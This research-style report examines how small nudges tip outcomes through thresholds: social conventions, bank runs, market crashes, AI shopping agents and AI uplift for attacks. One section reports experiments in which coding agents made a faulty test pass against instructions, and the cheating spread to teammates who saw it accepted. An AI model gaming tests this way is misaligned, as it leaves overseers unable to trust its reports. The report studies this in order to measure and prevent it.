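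In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) reversed the song popularity ranking that participants saw. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The effect may not have lasted, however. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzed the music experiments and found that better songs were still recovering when the trials ended. A "better" option here is one that at least half of people would choose if they didn't know what others had chosen. Suppose only 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them will choose it. That is a smaller majority than before, so the next group will see a weaker signal. In the paper's new experiment, which used longer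 sequences of choices, the better option eventually won every trial.

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains why only some early leads last. Suppose 45% of people choose option A when A and B are equally popular. If a slight lead for A raises that figure to 55%, the lead will grow and may become permanent. If it raises the figure to only 48%, the lead will shrink.

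In general, the less appealing option can keep a lasting lead if its chance of being chosen jumps by more than the other option's advantage at a tie when it moves from just behind to just ahead. In the example, B's advantage is 10 points (55% against 45%), so a jump from 35% to 55% (20 points) is large enough, but one from 42% to 48% (6 points) is not. When Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments on political preferences, facts and taste, this condition correctly sorted most cases.

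A small push therefore matters most when two options are nearly tied and people respond to which one is ahead. A website can strengthen that response by sorting options by popularity. If people don't respond to which option is ahead, the effect of the push will probably fade.

### How large a minority can change a group?

Some behaviors spread only after a certain share of a group, known as the critical mass, has adopted them. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of participants each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added a committed minority who always used a different one.

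In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, most of the other members switched. In one matched pair of groups, the minority succeeded only in the group where it had one extra committed person.

People in this game try to guess what name their next partner will type, based on what their recent partners typed. When there are only a few dissenters, people miss an occasional payment but still earn more by using the old name. When there are enough dissenters, some people earn more by switching, and each person who switches gives the others more reason to follow.

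The 25% figure applies to this game, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal. Earlier theories and case studies had suggested thresholds from 10% to 40%. Participants' only reason to keep the old name was money, and people who care about a custom may resist longer. The experiment also had only ten groups, although the contrast between them was stark.

### Conventions among AI agents

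Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had AI agents play a similar game. Agents in groups of 24, all running the same language model, met in random pairs and each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent knew only its own last few games. With three of the four models tested, groups agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

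Groups often agreed on a particular letter more than chance would predict. In their first game, agents running Llama 3.1 showed no detectable preference between Q and M, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third game, after different experiences with other agents, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups settled on M far more often than on Q. Testing one agent with no history would not have revealed this bias.

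The critical mass varied widely. With Llama 3, a committed minority of 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention took a 67% majority. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents. We therefore can't assume that a critical mass measured in people applies to AI agents, or that one model's critical mass applies to another.

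These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nothing was at stake in the choice of a letter. Critics have also suggested that the models may have learned the expected behavior from published accounts of such games. The researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) and acknowledged that more work is needed. The objection matters less for assessing a system of agents than for a theory of how conventions arise, because agents that reproduce a pattern from their training data still converge.

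### Cheating among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating, which developers want to prevent, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report the problem and not to tailor their code to the test. An agent cheated if it made the test pass anyway. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7% cheated.

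Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Because these were live teams, the agents who saw cheats might have differed in other ways, such as having a problem that was easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore ran a further experiment that controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

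| Model | Cheated with no cheat in view | With one accepted cheat | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In Granovetter's terms, the rows roughly show how thresholds are distributed. Most gpt-4.1 agents had a threshold of one, so a team would usually be honest until the first accepted cheat, after which almost all of them would cheat. About a third of gpt-5.6-terra agents stayed honest even after three accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested with an accepted cheat in view, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so such a cascade would not start among its agents.

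The high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to make the faulty test pass.

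To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the latest code of six neighbors but not whether the check had accepted it. One agent in each network was a planted cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents who had at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among those who had none.

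That gap shows that cheating clustered among neighbors, but copying may not explain all of it. Some agents cheated before any neighbor had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a new problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Spread is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which misbehavior seemed to pass among agents through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they might have misbehaved without it. The foundation says it is not yet clear how strong the spread was.

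### Why a trial of separate individuals misses spread

A standard trial assigns people at random to use an AI system or not, then compares the two groups' average outcomes. The difference equals the full effect only if one person's treatment doesn't change another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference.

Interference can hide a large effect completely. Take the version of Granovetter's crowd that produces one rioter, and suppose a message lowers each reader's threshold by 1. A researcher sends it to 50 of the 100 people, chosen at random. There is about a 75% chance that at least one of the two people with a threshold of 2 receives it, which leads all 100 people to riot. In that case, the researcher finds 50 rioters among those who got the message and 50 among those who didn't, and reports an effect of zero. A comparison with a similar crowd that received no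 messages would have shown 100 rioters against one.

Comparing participants who are strangers is sound, but it misses any spread to people outside the study. Velez and colleagues' participants came from a pool of almost five million voters, so few are likely to have known each other. If the covert chatbot persuaded someone who then persuaded a friend, the friend was almost certainly outside the study. The one-point effect therefore estimates the push before any spread, and the study was not designed to measure R.

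Testing AI agents one at a time also misses how behavior spreads between them. When working alone, 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, but that rate was a poor guide to what the agents would do after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

### Trials that can detect spread, and what they cost

One solution is to randomize whole groups, such as towns, schools or teams of agents, and compare their outcomes. The measured effect then includes any spread within a group. Salganik's worlds and Centola's ten groups both follow this design.

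The cost is that people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional person adds less information. If n people are in groups of m, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people assigned individually, where ρ measures how alike members of a group are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 3,160 people in towns of 100 and ρ at 0.05, the trial is worth about 530 individuals. In a strong cascade, nearly everyone in a group ends up doing the same thing and ρ approaches 1. The trial is then worth only about 32, one for each town.

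Each group also has to be large enough for its outcome to settle, which is why Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 participants. Vaid's experiment used more than 9,000 agent sessions but had only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where neighbors also knew each other, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was real. If a cascade starts only once in 1,000 attempts, as in Watts's simulation, even a trial with 100 groups will probably produce none.

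Groups also have to be separate. If people in a town that uses a chatbot talk to people in a town that doesn't, the effect spreads to the second town and distorts the comparison. Researchers can keep online worlds and teams of AI agents apart almost perfectly, but towns and workplaces are harder to separate.

A two-stage trial can measure how much an effect spreads to people who were never exposed to the system. Researchers randomly choose some groups in which half the members will use the system and others in which nobody will. They then compare the non-users in the first set of groups with the members of the second. In the riot example, this comparison would detect the 50 rioters who never got the message. If researchers also want to find a critical mass, they need even more groups, because they have to vary the share of users from group to group.

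A less expensive approach is to randomize what individuals see other people doing. Vaid did this by changing the number of cheats in the record, and Salganik and Watts by reversing the popularity ranking. The results show how likely people are to act at each level of popularity, and a model such as Granovetter's can then estimate where a group will end up. The condition from Gelastopoulos and colleagues requires less data, only from around the point where two options are tied. But the estimate depends on later choosers responding as the participants did, and near a tipping point a small error in the measured response can change the predicted outcome from almost nobody to almost everybody.

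## Can small AI effects tip a market or start a bank run?

Depositors can have good reason to withdraw when others do, even if none of them is inclined to copy. A bank can't repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal may leave less for the people who wait.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows how a run can destroy a healthy bank. In the model, the bank puts deposits into investments that pay well if held to the end but return only the original sum if sold early. The bank still promises a small gain to anyone who withdraws early, because some depositors will turn out to need their money soon.

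Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank's investments grow by 50% if it holds them to the end, and it pays $110 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays out $2,750. The other $7,250 grows to $10,875, or $145 for each of the 75 who waited. If 80 people withdraw, the bank pays out $8,800. The remaining $1,200 grows to $1,800, or $90 for each of the 20 who waited, so they would have done better to take the $110. Waiting stops being worthwhile at 73 withdrawals, and after 90 the bank has only $100 left.

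The model therefore has two stable outcomes. If depositors expect no run, those who can wait leave their money in the bank, and it survives. If they expect a run, each is right to join it, and the bank fails even though its investments were sound. Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything could shift these expectations, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or "even sunspots."

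If nobody else reacts, a rumor that leads five more people to withdraw costs each person who waits about $1.40. But if the rumor convinces depositors that most of the others are about to withdraw, the bank fails. We can't tell which will happen from the average change in people's opinion of the bank, or from the model, which doesn't give a probability for either outcome.

### How small doubts create a cut-off

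*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) describes a theory that predicts which outcome will occur. In a global game, each person has slightly different, slightly inaccurate information about the situation.

Their simplest example applies to a bank. Let θ be the bank's strength and l the share of depositors who leave their money in. Staying is better than withdrawing if θ + l is more than 1. A bank with a strength above 1 is safe whatever depositors do, and one with a strength below 0 fails even if they all stay. In between, if everyone knows θ exactly, there are two stable outcomes: everyone stays or everyone withdraws.

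Now suppose each depositor has only a private estimate of θ, with a small error. Someone whose estimate is below 0 withdraws. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 thinks about half of the others have lower estimates and will withdraw, and so withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to people with slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 0.5. It also works downward to 0.5, starting from people who are sure to stay. A depositor with an estimate of exactly 0.5 expects half of the others to stay, which makes staying and withdrawing equally good.

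So everyone uses 0.5 as a cut-off, however small the errors are. Depositors can arrive at it without working through these steps. Morris and Shin point out that someone who treats every possible share of stayers as equally likely will make the same choice.

The cut-off is sharp. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, a bank with a strength of 0.53 loses 7% of its depositors, and one with a strength of 0.47 loses 93%.

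Suppose people believe a false rumor that lowers everyone's estimate of the bank's strength by 0.01. The bank then fares as if it were 0.01 weaker and there were no rumor. The rumor makes no difference to a bank at 0.8 but could ruin one at 0.505. The chance that the rumor causes a run is again the size of its effect multiplied by the density at the threshold. If a regulator thinks the bank's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4, the density is 1 and the rumor adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of a run.

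A rumor that everyone sees can have a much larger effect. Someone who reads an alarming headline learns something about the bank and also that other depositors have read it. Morris and Shin call the extra effect of this shared knowledge the publicity multiplier. In their formula, if public and private information are equally accurate, each with a standard deviation of about 0.65, news can influence decisions near the cut-off three times as much as its content alone would justify. If public information is accurate enough relative to private information, the single cut-off disappears and both outcomes become possible again, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

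An experiment that shows a false story to one person at a time measures how much the story changes that person's view of the bank. It can easily miss the effect of knowing that thousands of other depositors have seen the story too.

### A British test of AI-generated rumors

In February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study in which they used generative AI to create false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that money in banks wasn't safe. They showed such material to people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that of 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. Roughly 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The researchers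 projected that £10 of targeted advertising could lead customers to withdraw up to £1 million.

These are stated intentions, and telling a pollster that you would move your money is easier than moving it, which takes some effort and often a second account. The combined 60.8% also doesn't show how much the material changed people's answers, because some might have given the same answer after reading ordinary news. The participants were certain to see the material, whereas most people scroll past an advertisement.

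Chen and colleagues' experts gave carry-over rates of 14% and 1% for political advertisements. If we use those rates as a rough guide, only 8.5% or 0.6% of the people reached would move their money, even if the false stories accounted for the whole 60.8%.

An effect of a few percent could still matter to a bank near the threshold for a run, especially if people shared the story widely enough to make it public knowledge. The study doesn't show how many banks are that close. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the case as a hazard because no run had occurred.

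### Deposit insurance and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

Many of the people polled had little reason to run. British deposit insurance then covered £85,000 per person at each bank, which is more than most savers have. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, full insurance rules out a run, because leaving money in the bank is safe whatever other depositors do. If depositors trust the guarantee, the government may never have to pay anything.

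A bank can also suspend withdrawals. If the bank in the example stopped paying after 50 withdrawals, the remaining 50 people would each receive $135 at the end, so nobody who could wait would have a reason to withdraw early. But if 60 people needed their money early, ten of them couldn't get it.

Deposit insurance in the United States covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, which left about 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank uninsured. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025). That was about a quarter of all deposits. Depositors had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later the government guaranteed all of its deposits.

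AI-generated rumors had no known part in this run, and the bank's losses were real. In Morris and Shin's terms, the bank was already close to the cut-off when the bad news became public. To estimate what a false rumor could do, an assessor should therefore look at a bank's uninsured deposits and unrealized losses before considering how persuasive the rumor is.

### Ten thousand people and one model

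AI can also push a total toward a threshold without any rumor, if many people rely on the same system. If 10,000 people each choose independently between two options at even odds, the share choosing either one has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. If they all use the same AI model, and it raises each person's chance of choosing the first option to 52%, the expected share choosing it rises by 2 percentage points, four times the standard deviation.

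Suppose harm occurs if the share reaches 51%. The chance of harm is about 2% with independent choices and about 98% with the biased model. If an assessor knows the size of the bias but not its direction, the average expected shift is zero, but the chance of harm is about 49%. Twenty models with separate 2-point biases in random directions, each used by the same number of people, would typically shift the overall share by less than half a point.

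This comparison overstates how independently people act, because news and prices already move many of them together. If those influences give the share a standard deviation of 3 points from one occasion to the next, adding a shared 2-point bias in an unknown direction raises it only to 3.6 points.

Using several models also helps less if they make similar mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this. For N traders whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

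(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

To estimate ρ, they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were so correlated across models that averaging over any number of such models would eliminate only about half of the variance. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but sharing a developer made no detectable difference. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the link with capability needs testing on more models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a similar result, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

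### Do AI traders herd?

Traders can move together because they copy one another or because they interpret the same information in the same way. AI agents seem less likely than people to copy others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in research for the US Federal Reserve, repeated a classic experiment in which each trader sees a private signal and the other traders' decisions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reports that the AI agents followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human finance professionals. Cascades affected 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the humans'.

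This is reassuring about copying, but agents that ignore one another can still all sell at once if they read the same headline. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that models in another study copied analysts' ratings when shown them, and that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the effect of AI traders depended on the information they shared. When they had an accurate signal of an asset's value, replacing random traders with them brought prices closer to that value. Acting alike helped because they all corrected the same mistakes. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Real news is rarely so unanimous, so the experiment is closer to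 a stress test than a forecast.

Wang and Saxena looked for the number of agents needed to cause a crash. They found that three recent models each sold their whole holding after a single fake headline. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way, one such headline caused a crash in every run. In another test, without any false news, 400 agents that sold whenever prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The figure of 400 is specific to the simulated market, and a market with more buyers would absorb more selling.

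US exchanges pause trading in a stock after some sharp price moves, but none of the 300 simulated runs with a fake headline triggered this pause. Two other controls prevented both effects. One froze orders automatically, without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other set strict loss limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena found neither control in the released code of seven academic trading systems. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported that AI agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts.

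### Why some crashes reverse

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Companies in the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion in value within minutes. The agency quickly denied the story, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

A false story can thus move a price very far and still do limited lasting damage. Once investors know that the price is too low, they can profit by buying, and their purchases raise it again. The losses fall mainly on people who sold in the minutes before it recovered. By contrast, a bank that has sold its investments at a loss to pay depositors can't undo those sales when the rumor turns out to be false.

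Trading halts work best when the truth will emerge soon. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading in the shares, and they regained most of the loss that day. A halt can do much less when the bad news is true, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank.

### When an early lead becomes permanent

Competition between products can also have two stable outcomes. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, both become more useful as more people adopt them. Half of newcomers naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If either technology gets far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the other group's preference, so every later newcomer chooses it and the market is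 "locked in."

Until then, A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for which technology wins. The table compares a small head start with a small lasting bias, based on that formula.

| Lead that locks in the market | Chance A wins with no push | With two extra customers at the start | If 51% of newcomers prefer A |
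|---|---|---|---|
| 20 customers | 50% | 55% | 69% |
| 100 customers | 50% | 51% | 98% |

A head start matters most when a small lead can lock in the market. The one-point bias matters more when lock-in takes longer, because the bias affects every new buyer. An AI model that many buyers consult is more like the bias than the head start, at least until its developer changes the model.

After lock-in, a bias of this size doesn't change the outcome. Arthur notes that a small subsidy won't revive the losing technology, while a large one may drive out the winner. An assessor who measures a one-point effect in a mature market might therefore find it harmless, even though the same effect would have decided the outcome a few years earlier.

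Not every market tips toward one technology. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, the effects of early chance events even out and two competing technologies share the market. They can also share it if the benefits of popularity level off before either gets far enough ahead to take over.

### What AI shopping agents choose

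*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a mock online store. Each model saw eight products and had to buy one for a typical person, while the researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some stapler brands never sold. Real users would often state preferences, which should spread purchases more widely.

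Features unrelated to quality strongly affected which products the models chose. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row could raise its chance of selection fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. If millions of shoppers used that model, a single update would change how products were selected for all of them at once.

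These biases depend on the setting, though. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents dealt with restaurants and contractors, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for the businesses listed first. But agents favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time across the models tested. A business that replied slightly sooner could therefore win most of the customers without being better or cheaper.

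Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite the description of one product in each category. This raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on which model did the shopping. Market share didn't detectably change in three-quarters of cases, but the largest gain was 23.6 points.

Whether a gain like that becomes permanent depends on the feedback between sales and reviews. The agents preferred products with more reviews, and products that sell more usually collect more. But by the study's estimates, a product with four times as many reviews as an otherwise identical rival would make only 1.8 to 2.8 times as many new sales. If reviews grow in proportion to sales, its lead would gradually shrink.

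A label could reverse this. Marking a product "Overall Pick" raised its chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%. If a store gave that label to whichever of two identical products had sold more, the same estimates imply that the leader would outsell its rival by more than two to one as soon as it moved ahead, and that its lead would grow to at least six to one and stay there. Allouah and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that every shopper uses the same model. A store could avoid the problem by basing the label on something other than sales.

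## What does a small average gain mean when an attack needs every step to succeed?

Elections and bank runs have thresholds because many people's actions add up to a total. A biological or cyber attack may be the work of one person or a small group, and it succeeds only if they complete every step, so someone who completes nine steps out of ten has not carried out the attack. Researchers who study how AI might help such people measure uplift, which is how much more able a person is to do something with the AI system than without it. They often measure uplift on single steps, so an assessor has to work out how a small gain on each step changes the chance of completing them all.

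### Multiplying the steps

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances of completing each step. With ten steps at 60% each, that is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If an AI system raises every step to 65%, the chance becomes 1.3%. An 8% relative increase in each step's chance of success therefore more than doubles the chance of completing the chain, although the absolute increase is less than one percentage point.

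The same five-point gain has very different effects on people with different starting skills.

| Chance on each of ten steps | Whole chain before | Whole chain after a five-point gain on every step | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.003% | 0.002 points | 4.7 times |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.7 points | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 10.7% | 19.7% | 9.0 points | 1.8 times |
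| 90% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 25.0 points | 1.7 times |

These figures assume that the gain reaches every step. If one step stays at 2%, the whole chain can't exceed 2%, even if AI makes the other nine certain, and if one step stays at zero, the chain can't succeed at all. The same gain helps most on the hardest step. Raising one step from 60% to 65% makes the chain 1.08 times as likely to succeed, but raising one from 5% to 10% makes it twice as likely.

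An attacker may also be able to retry a failed step. Three independent tries at each step raise a 60% chance of completing that step to 94%, and the chance of completing all ten steps from 0.6% to 52%. Retrying is usually easier with software than with laboratory work. But a failure can expose an attacker, and someone who doesn't understand a mistake is likely to repeat it.

### When the same people succeed at every step

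Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the right chance for the whole attack if each step's chance is measured among people who completed all the earlier steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the chances this way in a model of expected harm from cyberattacks. Multiplying averages taken over everyone can give a badly wrong answer, because people who complete the early steps tend to be more able than the rest.

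Suppose half of a group has a 90% chance at each of ten steps and the other half has a 30% chance. The average is 60%, as before. But people who pass the first step have a 75% chance at the second, and those who pass both have an 84% chance at the third, because the less able members tend to drop out. A randomly chosen member has a 17.4% chance of completing all ten steps, about 29 times the chance for ten independent steps at 60% each.

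Correlation between steps makes the relative gain from AI smaller and the absolute gain larger. If everyone in this group improves by five percentage points on every step, the chance of full success rises from 17.4% to 29.9%, which is 1.7 times as likely and an increase of 12.5 percentage points. If the steps were independent, full success would become 2.2 times as likely, but the increase would be 0.7 percentage points.

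The effect of a five-point average gain per step also depends on who improves. If the whole gain goes to the less able half of the group, they rise from 30% to 40% on each step, and the group's rate of full success hardly changes. If it all goes to the more able half, they rise from 90% to 100%, and half of the group now completes the chain.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest test of uplift in physical laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the research nonprofit Active Site, then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the test, and the Frontier Model Forum co-funded and coordinated it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

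For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used low-risk materials to work on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off.

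The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete all three, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few completions.

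The results were more consistent when the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, with the AI group ahead on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model fitted to all the tasks after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times (0.69 to 2.35).

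Hong and colleagues conclude that the models were associated with a modest benefit for novices but did not substantially increase their completion of complex procedures. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also shows that success on one step can be correlated with success on others, which makes completing every step more likely than the separate rates imply. If the three tasks were independent, multiplying their success rates would give the share of participants expected to complete all three, which is 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group. The actual shares were 5.2% and 6.6%. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. But of the about nine people in the internet group who succeeded at virus production, five had also succeeded at cloning, compared with only 18%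 of the whole group. Some participants were evidently better or more persistent than others across tasks.

### How one bad step hid the others

Critics and supporters of the trial disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought novices lacked hands-on skill, which text can't supply, and others thought the models weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis in which researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND read the AI users' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task.

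In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 AI users requested materials, and 56 of those asked for the right ones. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 33 people used the right materials, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

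Choosing materials and a method is computer work, and the AI models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right materials and method, and 41% had still succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Doubling the success rate on this task could double the rate for the whole chain if success rates on the other tasks stayed the same.

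That is probably an optimistic estimate of what better advice would do. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would have succeeded even with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how the others would have done.

### Trials on screen and on paper

Uplift is much larger on tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with access to several AI models or to the internet alone. The AI users were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026)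 suggests, from the contrast between these results and the laboratory trial, that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

A large gain on half of an attack's steps can still leave full success very rare. Suppose an attack has five digital steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and five physical steps, each with a 20% chance. If AI raises the chance for each digital step to 95% and doesn't help with the physical ones, full success becomes about ten times as likely, but its probability rises only from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 4,000. Even if every digital step were certain to succeed, the probability would be only 1 in 3,125.

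*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest newer trial, which measured planning. Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released or an ordinary search engine. Experts who didn't know which plans had AI help rated each step and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work, but nobody carried out any part of a plan.

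The experts judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. But their average estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted plan would deliver the weapon were as low as 7% for biological plans and 23% for radiological ones. Good instruction on individual steps evidently did not convince them that the whole plan would work.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer met the standard in a retest.

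The standard can miss a small gain spread over many steps. A rise from 60% to 65% on each step is only 5 percentage points, so it would not count on any of them. The chance of the whole attack succeeding would more than double, from 0.6% to 1.3%, but that rise would not count either. But a model can meet the standard with a large gain on a single step, even if another step remains almost impossible.

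### People who are already close

In absolute terms, a small gain in the chance of completing each step helps most when someone is already very likely to complete each one. A trial average can hide this if such people are rare. For example, among 1,000 potential attackers, 990 might have a 30% chance at each of ten steps and the other ten an 80% chance. If all of them tried, we would expect about one to succeed. If an AI system raised the ten skilled people's chance at each step to 90% and did nothing for the others, the average chance per step would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the expected number of successes would rise to 3.5. A random sample of 77 people from this population would include none of the ten almost half the time.

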